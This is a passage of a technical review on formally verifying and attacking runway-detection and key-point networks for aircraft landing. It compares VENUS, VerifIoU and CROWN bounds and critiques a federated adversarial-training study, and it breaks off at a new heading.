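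At ε = 10⁻³, eight images are certainly fragile. The brightness results may add to that count, because adding 0.0005 to every pixel is also one of the noise patterns allowed at this ε. The two images that failed under that brightness change must therefore be fragile under noise too, even if VENUS found no counterexample. If both were among the 12 timeouts, the number known to be fragile rises to ten. The other timeouts remain undecided. The robust share is zero if every timeout is counted as a failure and 60 per cent if every timeout is counted as a success.

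Timeouts are common at intermediate perturbation sizes. When Botoeva and colleagues varied ε on a network for handwritten digits, VENUS had the most difficulty between 0.05 and 0.07, where the bounds were already loose but harmful images were still rare. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the Imperial and Boeing teams, shows the same pattern. They tested a Boeing classifier for vehicles and people near an aircraft, also on 20 images but with a two-hour limit. They proved all 20 robust at 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻³ they proved six robust, showed that two were not, and ran out of time on 12. At 10⁻² they proved none robust, showed that ten were not, and ran out of time on the other ten. The classifier seems more robust than the runway network at 10⁻³, but its test was far easier because it only had to keep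 one label, while the U-Net had to keep 16 positions.

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues note that a longer time limit would eventually settle the remaining images, since VENUS is complete. But Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* that the number of cases this kind of search can check grows only in proportion to the time limit. In the worst case, the number of cases to check doubles with each undecided ReLU, so a limit of six hours instead of three might allow the search to handle only one more.

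### Noise near the key points only

Kouvaros and colleagues also tested noise confined to rectangular patches around the key points. With ε = 0.01, ten times the level at which every earlier proof had failed, VENUS proved all the images robust for patches of size 2 but none for patches of size 64.

The number of pixels changed probably explains most of this. If patch size means side length, 16 patches of size 2 cover at most 64 pixels. In the FGSM estimate, the effect grows with ε times the number of pixels. That product is 0.64 for these patches and 12.5 for noise of 0.001 over the whole image. Although the patches change each pixel ten times as much, their estimated effect is about a twentieth as large, assuming equal gradients. Gradients are probably steeper near the key points, which would narrow the gap. A single patch of size 64 covers about a third of the image, and its product is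 41.

The patch test supports only the claim that faint changes to a few pixels around each key point do not move it. Kouvaros and colleagues present the patches as a more realistic case, in which parts of the scene are not clearly visible. But a patch of fog or a vehicle on a runway marking would change the pixels by dozens of grey levels, and ε = 0.01 allows a change of fewer than three.

### When one cell counts as a failure

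The pass criterion is strict. An image fails if even one of its 16 key points moves to the next cell, the same result as if all 16 had moved across the picture. The cells are fairly large, since each is one pixel of the reduced image and covers about 36 by 28 pixels of the original.

Even so, a move of one cell may hardly affect accuracy. If a runway corner lies almost on the border between two cells, the network gives both nearly the same activation, and a tiny change to the image can switch which is higher. The reported position then moves from half a cell too far left to half a cell too far right. The image counts as broken, although the error is as large as before.

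Near-ties like these could well explain the two images that failed when every pixel became brighter or darker by at most an eighth of a grey level. Such a faint, uniform change seems unlikely to hide a runway marking. The sample contains 320 key points, and two near-ties in different images would be enough to cause both failures. Kouvaros and colleagues do not report how far the key points moved, so the points may instead have jumped to a distant part of the image.

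They also did not measure the resulting position error. They conclude that the network is likely to introduce errors into the pose estimate in use, because the counterexamples often look identical to the originals. Such errors are plausible, but their importance depends on their size. The solver fits one pose to all 16 points, so a one-cell error in a single point has limited influence, while a much larger one could throw off the whole estimate. In *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023*, an interview published by his research group, SAIL, Kouvaros named system-level requirements as work still to do. Multiplying these shares by those proved for a box detector would not give a figure for a complete landing system, since the images and pass criteria differ.

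### Changes smaller than a grey level

If pixels run from 0 to 1, rounding to whole grey levels erases any perturbation within ε = 0.001. Whether the white-noise counterexamples could ever reach the network therefore depends on when the software rounds.

If it rounds the reduced image, all eight counterexamples disappear, and so do the smaller brightness failures. Of the failures in the table, only those at ±0.05 could remain, and only if the counterexample's change is too large for rounding to remove.

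But reducing the image from 4000 by 3096 pixels may also reintroduce fractional grey levels. Each pixel of the small image corresponds to nearly a thousand pixels of the original. If the software averages them and keeps the decimals, raising about 250 of those pixels by one grey level raises the average by a quarter of a level. An ordinary 8-bit camera could then produce the counterexamples. Conversion to grey has a similar effect because it takes a weighted average of three colours. Kouvaros and colleagues mention only "standard pre-processing techniques", so the processed images may or may not contain fractional levels.

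All of this assumes the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1. If the values ran from 0 to 255 instead, the noise and brightness changes would be 255 times smaller than the table shows, and the largest brightness change would be only a twentieth of a grey level. The contrast results would be unaffected, because multiplying every pixel by 1.05 has the same effect on either scale.

### Allowing for harmless shifts

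Later work from Carnegie Mellon University, partly with Boeing, shows how much the pass criterion matters. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) criticise the Imperial study for verifying the network in isolation and covering only very slight changes. They work backwards from the pose error that a user will accept. They use a linear approximation of the position solver to find which combinations of key-point shifts keep the pose within that limit, then use an optimisation to assign each key point its own allowance. The verifier treats all positions within an allowance as the same answer.

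Their images show parked airliners with 23 key points, not runways, so the percentages do not apply directly to Boeing's landing network. The results do show how much the tolerance matters. They allowed a pose error of 10 degrees about each axis, 4 metres along two axes and 20 metres along the third, which is already generous for an aircraft about to touch down. With that tolerance, they verified 57 per cent of images against brightness changes of one grey level and 56 per cent against changes of two. When they allowed a pose error 50 per cent larger, they verified 91.5 per cent against changes of one level.

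Separate allowances for each key point are still too strict. When a camera moves slightly, all the key points shift together, and the solver correctly computes a small change of pose. But separate allowances must be tight enough to guard against the worst combination of shifts in different directions. When Luo, Wei and colleagues sampled acceptable pose errors at the first tolerance, only about 3 in 100,000 kept every key point within its allowance.

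Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, therefore check all the key points jointly. They define the set of acceptable combined shifts and use an integer-programming solver to check whether any heatmaps the network might produce fall outside it. On the same task, both methods used the same network and images, with one vehicle, person or other object pasted into each image away from the aircraft. The method with separate allowances verified 47.5 per cent of images and the joint method 99.5 per cent. When the allowed pose error was halved, the figures were 0 and 99 per cent.

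At a tenth of the original tolerance, even the joint method verified only 10 per cent of the images, while 89 per cent passed a test on 100 random samples each. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to overestimated bounds, although random samples can also miss rare failures.

A joint criterion would probably eliminate some of the Boeing network's failures, especially any caused by near-ties. It might not help much with the 12 timeouts. Luo and Liu blend each original image with at most four variants, so at most four quantities vary, whereas white noise on the Boeing network's input varies 12,544.

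## Proving how far an Airbus and ONERA detector's runway box can move

Boeing's network finds key points directly in the camera image, while some detectors output a box instead. Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, devised a way to prove how far such a box can move. Their method gives a lower limit on the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, and this limit holds for every digital perturbation of a given size. They published it in 2024 and presented it at an avionics conference the following year under the name VerifIoU.

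### The network and the test

The network passes a 256 by 256 pixel colour image through three convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. It is shallow, but its layer sizes imply about 16.9 million weights, nearly all in the first fully connected layer, and about 918,000 ReLUs. It outputs four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners of a single box.

The network outputs no confidence score, so it reports a runway in every image. The proofs therefore cannot cover attacks that make the detector miss a runway or give a false candidate a higher score than the true one. Cohen and colleagues define their property for detectors with many candidates, but assume the same candidate keeps the highest score under every perturbation.

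They used 40 synthetic LARD images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles (about 0.6 to 2 kilometres). The true runway boxes cover 70 to 706 pixels. This tenfold range is about what would be expected from the distances, because a runway three times as far away covers about a ninth of the area in the image.

As in the Boeing study, the changes were white noise, brightness and contrast. An image passes if the IoU provably stays at 0.5 or above under every allowed change. Certified box accuracy is the share of images that pass. Unlike the Boeing test, this test compares the output with the true position, so an image cannot pass if the network misplaces the box before any change is made.

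The true box stays fixed throughout, which is reasonable when only pixel values change. Rossetti (2026) points out in the blog post *VerifIoU* that rotating or shifting the camera also moves the runway in the image, so a proof for such changes would have to move the true box too.

### Bounding the four coordinates

The method begins by finding a range for each of the four coordinates. The simplest way is interval bound propagation (IBP), which works out ranges layer by layer, as VENUS does in its first pass. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W and offsets b. If the inputs have ranges with centre μ and half-width r, the outputs have

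centre = Wμ + b

half-width = |W| r

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. At a ReLU, IBP simply applies the function to both ends of the range.

Removing the minus signs makes IBP's bounds loose. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units output 10 times and 9 times its value. If a box coordinate is the difference between the two outputs, it equals the pixel value and can vary by only 0.2. IBP computes ranges of 4 to 6 and 3.6 to 5.4 for the two units, but doesn't track that both depend on the same pixel. It therefore bounds the coordinate between −1.4 and 2.4, which after a single layer is already 19 times as wide as the true range.

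CROWN avoids this error by working backwards. It writes the quantity of interest as a formula in the previous layer's outputs, substitutes that layer's own formula, and repeats until only pixels remain (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026, *IoUCert*). In the example, this gives 10x − 9x = x, and so the correct range.

An undecided ReLU is not linear, so CROWN cannot substitute it exactly and instead encloses it between two straight lines. Like the relaxed switches in VENUS's solver, these lines allow outputs that the real ReLU would not give, and the errors can accumulate.

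CROWN-IBP is a cheaper compromise that uses IBP for the hidden layers and works backwards only from the output.

IBP alone certified none of the boxes. According to *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024), this is typical of networks trained in the ordinary way, although IBP works reasonably well on networks trained to have tight bounds.

### From coordinate ranges to the lowest IoU

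The next step is to find the lowest IoU that any box within the four ranges could have. IoU is neither linear nor convex, so it is hard to minimize with a general-purpose solver. But if the left edge of a box slides from far left to far right while the other edges stay fixed, the IoU rises until the edge reaches the true left edge and then falls. The lowest IoU within any range is therefore at one end of that range.

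The same is true of the other three edges, wherever the rest of the box is. Starting from any allowed box, one can move each edge in turn to whichever end of its range gives the lower IoU. The IoU never rises, and the result is one of the 2⁴ = 16 boxes with every edge at an end of its range. The lowest IoU among those 16 is therefore the exact minimum, except when the ranges of opposite edges meet. The box can then have zero area, and Cohen and colleagues set the minimum to zero.

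Take a true box of 40 by 20 pixels, a prediction that starts exactly on it, and edges that can each move by 3 pixels in either direction. The worst of the 16 boxes has every edge moved inwards. It measures 34 by 14 pixels and lies wholly inside the true box, so

IoU = 476 ÷ 800 = 0.595

Moving every edge outwards gives 0.669, and shifting the whole box diagonally gives 0.648. The image passes.

Plain interval arithmetic instead computes a range for each operation in the IoU formula. The predicted area lies between 476 and 1,196, and the overlap between 476 and 800. The combined area is 800 plus the predicted area minus the overlap, so it could be as large as 800 + 1,196 − 476 = 1,520. The lower limit on IoU is then 476 ÷ 1,520, or 0.313, and the image fails. This limit combines the area of the largest possible box with the overlap of the smallest, and no single box has both. The upper limit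 is 1.68, although an IoU can't exceed 1.

For this box, the exact minimum stays above 0.5 as long as each edge moves by less than 3.8 pixels. Plain interval arithmetic can certify only movements of up to 1.7 pixels. The exact calculation takes longer, but both take negligible time compared with bounding the coordinates.

The minimum is exact only for the ranges used to compute it. The calculation assumes the four edges can move independently, but the network may move them together. If a perturbation could only shift the 40-by-20 box without resizing it, the real minimum would be 0.648 instead of 0.595.

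### How much the method certified

The table gives certified box accuracy with CROWN bounds on the coordinates. The grey levels assume pixel values from 0 to 1. For contrast changes, they refer to a white pixel.

| Change | Largest allowed | In grey levels | Plain interval arithmetic | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
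| White noise | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 2.6 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 5.1 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 7.7 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

At a noise level of 0.0006, the exact calculation raises the share of images certified from one in 36 to three in four, with the same network and coordinate ranges.

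The certified perturbations are small. All the noise levels in the table are below half a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase them. The brightness results cover changes that a camera could record, but only up to two grey levels, and at that size a third of the images already lack a proof.

The noise and brightness results also seem to come from 36 images, not 40, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 36 but not out of 40. Cohen and colleagues may have left out four images on which the unperturbed box was already wrong. If so, the 97.2 per cent at the lowest noise level would be 87.5 per cent of all 40. The contrast percentages fit a total of 97 images, a number Cohen and colleagues don't explain, so they may come from a different set. With 36 images, each one counts for nearly three percentage points, and because all of them show one airport, the results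 may not hold for other runways.

### Why small boxes fail first

The same movement in pixels lowers the IoU far more for a small box. If the true box measures 12 by 8 pixels and every edge can move inwards by 3, the predicted box can shrink to 6 by 2 pixels, which gives an IoU of 12 ÷ 96 = 0.125. To keep the IoU above 0.5, each edge must move by less than 1.4 pixels. For a box of 10 by 7 pixels, the size of the smallest runways in the test, the limit is 1.2 pixels.

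This fits what Cohen and colleagues saw along an approach. They applied a brightness change of up to 0.002, half a grey level, to a series of images and found that the box became unstable when the aircraft was too far away. The guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in the worst image. They also report that every box in their sample passed at that brightness change, so the worst image was presumably not in it.

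Box size may not be the only cause. A distant runway also gives the network less detail, which could widen the coordinate ranges. Cohen and colleagues do not report those ranges, so the two effects cannot be separated. Their test on handwritten digits suggests that the ranges matter a great deal. Each digit's box was 28 by 28 pixels, large enough to tolerate movements of up to 4.1 pixels, but only 66.6 per cent of those boxes passed at a noise level of 0.0004, compared with 97.2 per cent of the much smaller runway boxes. The digit detector was a different network, and its coordinates were evidently harder to bound.

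Shrinking the whole view to 256 by 256 pixels causes part of the problem, because it leaves a runway two kilometres away with about 70 pixels. A system able to verify larger images could tolerate an error of more pixels on the same runway, but an attacker would also have more pixels to change.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest either a safety net around the detector or training that rewards provable stability. The IoU calculation is fast enough to run inside a training loop. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nirala and Sarkar have since used IBP to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 runway detector on LARD crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

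### An unproved image is not a broken one

CROWN is an incomplete method, so an image that it fails to certify may still be robust. At a noise level of 0.0008, it certified 10 of 36 images. Cohen and colleagues ran no attacks, which might have shown that some of the other 26 were not robust, so the robust share could be anything from 27.8 to 100 per cent.

The choice of bounding method alone can greatly change how many images are certified as robust. At a noise level of 0.0004, with the exact IoU calculation, CROWN-IBP certified 8.3 per cent of the images and CROWN certified 97.2 per cent. CROWN-IBP failed to certify 33 of the 36 images, but the network was provably robust on at least 32 of those, so a failed certification does not mean that an attack succeeded.

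Brückner and colleagues, from the company Safe Intelligence and Imperial College London, settled the question for other runway detectors. They added an IoU calculation to VENUS, the complete verifier that the Imperial team had used on Boeing's network. They call the networks in the VerifIoU work toy models, which is unfair by number of weights, since their own SSD, a standard single-pass detector, has 11.3 million. But SSD and the YOLOv3 variant they also tested are much closer to detectors in everyday use, because they produce many candidate boxes at several scales, each with a confidence score. A proof for them must cover every candidate that could get the highest score.

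For each network they took 50 LARD images that it handled correctly. With 128-by-128 images, the results for changes in brightness were as follows.

| Largest change | SSD proved robust | SSD broken | YOLOv3 proved robust | YOLOv3 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 41 | 42 | 8 |

None of these runs timed out. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is 26 grey levels, more than ten times the largest brightness change in the table for Cohen and colleagues' network. Better proofs, more robust networks, smaller images or larger runways could explain the gap. The failures are still real, and in one counterexample the IoU of a YOLOv3 box fell from 0.89 to 0.11.

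The YOLOv3 results for the largest brightness changes need to be read with care, because Brückner and colleagues still proved 12 of the 50 images robust at a change of 1.0, which would turn a real photograph completely white. Presumably the proof allows pixel values beyond the normal limits, so the runway still stands out from the grass.

Another experiment by Brückner and colleagues shows that the number of images proved robust depends strongly on how easy the network is to verify. They trained two versions of YOLOv3 on 64-by-64 images, one with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, and one with average pooling. Average pooling is linear, so it adds no error to the bounds. The two networks were almost equally accurate, with mAP scores of 86.9 and 86.6 per cent at an IoU of 0.5. Under brightness changes of up to 0.5, they proved 47 images robust for average pooling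 and none for max pooling. But they found counterexamples for only five of the max-pooling images, and verification timed out on the other 45.

Brückner and colleagues also improved the IoU calculation. SSD and YOLO predict a box's centre, width and height, which software then converts to corners. Bounding the corners separately ignores the link between opposite edges. If only the centre can move, by up to 3 pixels in each direction, separate corner ranges allow a 12-by-8 box to shrink to 6 by 2, with an IoU of 0.125. But the box can only shift, so its lowest IoU is 0.306. Working with the centre and size directly made the IoU ranges more than 50 per cent tighter on average. The gain in speed was small, however, and on SSD with a brightness change of 0.05 the new calculation was slightly slower, averaging 405 seconds per run against 390 for Cohen and colleagues' version. The tighter limits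 saved some splitting but took longer to compute.

Brückner and colleagues also tested motion blur, which, like brightness and contrast, varies very few quantities. They did not test white noise, the change that matters for most digital attacks, so it is still unknown whether Cohen and colleagues' 26 undecided images contain real failures. Faint attacks do work on larger LARD detectors. Lébé and colleagues found that a white-box attack cut a standard SSD's mAP from 95.1 to 1.6 per cent.

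### Other guarantees for boxes

Some proofs about detectors don't cover the box's position. In the YOLO benchmark of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a network passes if at least one of its 845 candidate boxes still detects the object with enough confidence. Such a proof rules out a missed object but not a misplaced box. Cohen and colleagues' proof covers the box's position but not whether the object is still detected.

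Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) did include position in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*. They encoded the IoU formula as extra network layers so that an existing verifier could handle it. According to Brückner and colleagues, this encoding gives loose bounds on the division, maximum and minimum operations, much as plain interval arithmetic does.

Median smoothing, which Lébé and colleagues also describe, adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each and takes the median box. This box provably cannot move far if the total change to the image is small. The method doesn't require analysing the network's layers and works with large detectors, but it needs about 2,000 runs for each image. At Daedalean's six images a second, that would be about 12,000 runs a second.

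*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee for YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 runway detectors. Conformal prediction uses a detector's errors on a set of labelled images to set margins that should hold for a chosen share of similar images. The method handles full-size detectors easily, but its guarantee does not extend to attacked images, because they are not similar to the labelled ones in the sense the method requires.

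### Joining the box proofs to Boeing's

Cohen and colleagues also estimate the robustness of a complete landing system that runs their detector first and Boeing's key-point network second. For each share of images certified, they take the smaller of the perturbation sizes certified for the two networks. They certified every box from the detector at a noise level of 0.0002, and Kouvaros and colleagues proved the key-point network robust on every image at 0.00000001, so the estimate for the combined system is 0.00000001. For brightness, the combined estimate is 0.00005 if every image must pass and 0.006 if 80 per cent must.

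They call the combination naive, and it is not a result about any system. Nobody has connected these two networks. The networks received different images, and Boeing's images showed the whole camera view instead of a crop around a detected box.

Even if both stages were tested on the same images, the arithmetic would hold only where at least one stage passes every image. At a brightness change of 0.006, 86.1 per cent of the detector's boxes are certified, and the key-point network passes at least 80 per cent of its images. If the two stages failed on different images, as few as 66 per cent would pass both.

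A more basic gap lies between the two proofs. In a system like Daedalean's, the box determines which part of the image the next network receives. Cohen and colleagues' certificate guarantees only that the IoU stays above 0.5, so the box can still shift sideways by up to a third of its width. When the box moves, the crop moves with it, and bright runway markings land on pixels that previously showed grass. Those pixels change by dozens of grey levels, while the Boeing proofs cover only faint changes to a fixed image. Closing the gap would require proving that the key-point network tolerates every crop that the certified boxes allow, with the pixel changes added on top.

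### A classifier for taxiing

Airbus has also worked with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on a network for use on the ground. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) tests a prototype that labels a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. The prototype does not locate a runway, so the results are only indirect evidence about runway detectors. But the images come from video of real aircraft in operation, and the test set is far larger, with 1,145 images that the network labelled correctly. The network is small, with about 8,000 ReLUs. Marabou, a complete verifier, searched for perturbations that change the label.

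The classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. In the main tests of both, on 1,097 images, Marabou proved 235 robust to noise of up to 0.05, or 13 grey levels, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided. With brightness changes ten times as large, it proved 958 robust and found counterexamples for 139. For contrast, it proved 1,103 of the 1,145 images robust to changes of 10 per cent and 839 to changes of 50 per cent. In Cohen and colleagues' figures, brightness changes also had to be roughly ten times as large as noise before the certified share fell to about the same level. Some gap is inevitable because the allowed noise includes every brightness change of the same size.

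A noise level of 0.05 is 50 times the level at which Cohen and colleagues could certify none of their boxes, but the taxiing classifier is probably not 50 times as robust. The FGSM estimate multiplies ε by the number of inputs, and the classifier has only 1,024 inputs, so the product is about 51 for the classifier and 197 for the detector. The classifier also only has to keep the same label, whereas the detector has to keep four box edges in place.

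Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues tested combinations of noise and brightness on a grid. They extended each proof to all smaller changes and each counterexample to all larger ones, which settled 59 per cent of the cases without running the verifier. The same approach could narrow down the smallest change that makes a network fail on each runway image. For Boeing's network, it would help to fill the untested gap between noise levels of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³.

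## Lancaster University's test of seven attacks on LARD images

Formal proofs of robustness so far cover only fairly small networks and small images, so researchers have to test a large network by attacking it and measuring the damage. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Yi Li, Plamen Angelov and three colleagues at Lancaster University ran seven attacks on a network with 307 million weights and also trained it to resist them. They report that, on synthetic LARD images, the training and the other parts of their method cut the error under attack from 52.5 to 21.4 per cent. This improvement is hard to judge because they never state ε or make clear what the error is a percentage of.

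### Five clients and one network

The backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, is a vision transformer called ViT-L/16. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and repeatedly updates each patch's features using those of all the others. Li and colleagues first trained it on 35,000 road images from tvtLANE, a lane-detection data set, because they expected lanes and runways to have similar features. They then adapted it to runways with 100 passes through the LARD images.

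LARD's training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. Five simulated clients each received 2,800 randomly chosen images, and the remaining 433 were used for validation. The test set contained 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports and 103 frames from videos of real landings.

The clients trained the network by federated learning, which lets several organisations build one network without exchanging their images. Airlines, for example, could keep their cockpit footage private. Each round has four steps:

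1. A central server sends the current network to every client.
2. Each client trains it on its own images.
3. The clients return the changed weights to the server but keep the images.
4. The server averages the weights, giving each client influence in proportion to its number of images.

With five equal clients, the last step is a plain average. The random split made the task easier than it would be in practice, because each client almost certainly had images from all 16 airports. Real airlines fly to different places, so their updates would differ more.

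Exchanging 307 million weights with each client in every round would be slow. Li and colleagues therefore froze the backbone and trained only a scale γ and a shift β for the features that each operation produces, along with the network's output layer. This is called scale-and-shift fine-tuning. If an operation computes wx + b, the adjusted result is

γ(wx + b) + β = (γw)x + (γb + β)

The right-hand side has the same form as the original operation, with new values for w and b. After training, developers can store those values in the network, which then runs as fast as before. Each client trains about 1.5 million numbers, or 0.5 per cent of the total. In 32-bit format, an update takes about 6 megabytes instead of 1.2 gigabytes.

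### Training on clean and attacked pairs

Neither federated learning nor scale-and-shift fine-tuning is designed to stop attacks. The defence is a form of adversarial training that Li and colleagues call adversarial feature learning. Each client makes an attacked copy of every clean image and trains on both. The loss is the squared difference between the features of the two copies, after each has had its own scale and shift:

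loss = average of ‖(γ₁x + β₁) − (γ₂a + β₂)‖²

In the formula, x is the clean image, a is the attacked one, and the subscripts mark the separate scales and shifts. A low loss means the attack has little effect on the features. But the formula doesn't include the runway's position, and a network that produced identical features for every image would bring the loss to zero, so training must have included a second loss that compared the output with the ground truth. The paper mentions only cross-entropy, as an example, but cross-entropy is meant for labels, and the reported errors are in distances and angles.

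Clean and attacked images also go through different normalisation layers. A normalisation layer subtracts a feature's average and divides by its spread, which keeps the values passed to later layers in a consistent range. Batch normalisation computes the average and spread over a batch of images. An attack shifts the features, so figures computed over a mixed batch fit neither group. If a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, its average over an even mix is 1, and subtracting that centres the clean images on −1 and the attacked ones on +1.

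The network uses batch normalisation for clean images and, for attacked images, random normalisation aggregation, which switches randomly between several types of normalisation.

In flight, the software cannot know whether an image has been attacked, so it cannot know which layers to use. Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose the layers in their tests. If they sent the attacked images through the layers meant for attacked images, their results depend on information that a landing system would not have.

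### The effect of each component

The seven attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, SSAH, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Applying each one to every test image gave 15,547 attacked synthetic images and 721 attacked real ones. The table shows the average error on these images with different parts of the method switched on.

| Adversarial feature learning | Federated learning | Scale and shift | Synthetic error | Real error |
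|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| No | No | Yes | 52.3% | 59.0% |
| No | Yes | No | 44.2% | 50.7% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Yes | No | No | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21.5% | 29.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 21.4% | 29.0% |

Training on attacked images helps most, lowering the synthetic error by 17 to 23 points, depending on which other parts are in use. Federated learning lowers it by 8 to 13 points. In the federated versions, scale-and-shift fine-tuning reduces communication and has almost no effect on the error. Without federated learning, it raises the defended network's error by about three points.

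Without an attack, the full method has an error of 19.5 per cent on synthetic images and 26.3 per cent on real ones. The attacks add only 1.9 and 2.7 percentage points.

The same subtraction is impossible for the undefended network, because Li and colleagues do not report its error on clean images. They do report clean errors for eight other methods, which range from 22.8 to 29.5 per cent on synthetic images. If the undefended network was about as accurate as those on clean images, the attacks roughly doubled its error. But it may have been much less accurate, in which case the attacks account for less of the 52.5 per cent.

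The missing figure would also show whether the defence made the network less accurate on ordinary images, as adversarial training often does. When Lébé and colleagues tried it on SSD with the Pascal VOC photographs of everyday objects, mAP on clean images fell from 78.7 to 64.1 per cent, while mAP under six attacks rose from less than 2 per cent to between 15 and 38 per cent. Four of the six attacks were not used in training, so the protection extended to new attacks, but every attack still lowered mAP substantially. Given these results, a rise of 1.9 points on LARD is surprisingly small. The two studies use different measures and images, so they cannot be compared directly, but a very small ε or a badly aimed attack could produce the same result as a very robust network.

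The eight other methods are not strong baselines either. The best of them on clean images, CS-ResNet, comes from work on radar images, and another from a study of visibility at airports. Li and colleagues plot these methods' errors under attack and describe a significant loss of accuracy. They trained all eight on the "same data as the proposed method", but it is unclear whether this included the attacked images. If it did not, the comparison mainly shows the benefit of adversarial training, which the table above isolates better.

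### An error in per cent of what?

The error is an average over six quantities that describe the aircraft's pose: distance along the approach, vertical and lateral path angles, yaw, pitch and roll. An error of 21.4 per cent therefore does not mean that the network missed 21.4 per cent of the runways, and it does not show how many boxes would pass at an IoU of 0.5. The paper's illustrations show boxes around runways, but the text does not explain how the system derives the six pose values from a box.

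The paper also does not specify what the errors are divided by. They may be divided by the true value, so that an error of 100 metres at a distance of 1,000 metres is 10 per cent. But this method gives very large percentages for angles near zero. If the true yaw is 0.1 degrees and the network predicts 1.1, the error is 1,000 per cent. In LARD, yaw, roll and the lateral angle all vary around zero, so an average of about 20 per cent would be hard to achieve.

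The error could also be a percentage of the range that each quantity covers in the data set. Ducoffe and colleagues define LARD's distances as running from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, while the vertical angle spans 1.6 degrees, the lateral angle and pitch 8 degrees each, and yaw and roll 20 degrees each. If so, an error of 21.4 per cent would be about 1.2 kilometres in distance or 4.3 degrees in roll.

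On that reading the results look poor. A program that ignored the image and always guessed the middle of the range would have an average error of 25 per cent if the true values were evenly spread. It would do better on LARD, because Ducoffe and colleagues drew positions from a bell curve centred on the middle of each range. The full method's 19.5 per cent error on clean images might therefore be no better than this guess. The undefended network's 52.5 per cent would be worse than the guess could be on any image, since no value in the range is more than half its width from the middle. Li and colleagues may have used a different divisor, but without knowing it, nobody can convert their results into metres or degrees.

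The Lancaster averages also don't show whether the errors were moderate on every image or huge on a few. When Theau and Ducoffe ran a differentiable position solver on the corners their network had found, the median relative error was 6.8 per cent, but a few extremely wrong estimates raised the mean to 58.6 per cent. They also count the images on which the position error stays within 1,000 metres, a figure with a clear meaning for a landing.

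Li and colleagues do not say how they obtained six true values for each of the 103 real frames. Ducoffe and colleagues took these frames from landing videos and marked the runway corners by hand. They had no record of the aircraft's position, and for distance they give only the time left until landing. Estimating the pose from the corners requires the camera's field of view, and the videos came with no description of the camera. Because Li and colleagues do not explain their true values, the errors they report on real images deserve less weight than those on synthetic ones.

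### How strong were the attacks?

Neither the preprint nor the accepted conference version gives ε, the number of steps or the step size for any attack, or the resolution of the images that the network received. An error of 52.5 per cent would be alarming if the attacks had changed each pixel by half a grey level, but unremarkable for a change of 50 grey levels. Lébé and colleagues, by contrast, give a limit on the total change, run each attack for 40 to 100 steps and list each attack's score separately.

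It is also unclear what the attacker knew. Li and colleagues describe white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks in general terms but do not say which kind they used. All seven attacks are normally white-box, but the perturbations may have been computed for a different network from the one being tested. One illustration shows a single FGSM image beside the results of two networks, only one of which had adversarial training. If both networks received that image, its perturbation was computed for at most one of them. If all the attacks targeted the undefended network, the defended one faced only transferred perturbations, which are usually weaker.

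DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack are all designed to change the label a network predicts. A network that estimates distances and angles predicts no label, and the paper does not describe adapting these attacks to it.

All results are averages over the seven attacks. If six of them had no effect on the full method, leaving the error at 19.5 per cent, the seventh could have raised it to 32.8 per cent and the average would still be 21.4. An attacker would choose the seventh, and a worst-case score for each image, like the one Halmosi and colleagues used, would have revealed such an attack.

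The training images came from the same attack algorithms as the test images, so the tests did not include an attack that was new to the defence. One network may have been trained on all seven attacks, or a separate network may have been trained for each. If each attack had its own network, no single network achieved the 21.4 per cent.

Li and colleagues also do not report an adaptive attack, which is a serious gap because the normalisation is random. An ordinary gradient attack computes its perturbation for one random choice of layers, but the network may use a different choice when it processes the image. The perturbation can then fail even though other, equally small ones would work. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many random choices before each step.

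### Why federated learning seems to help

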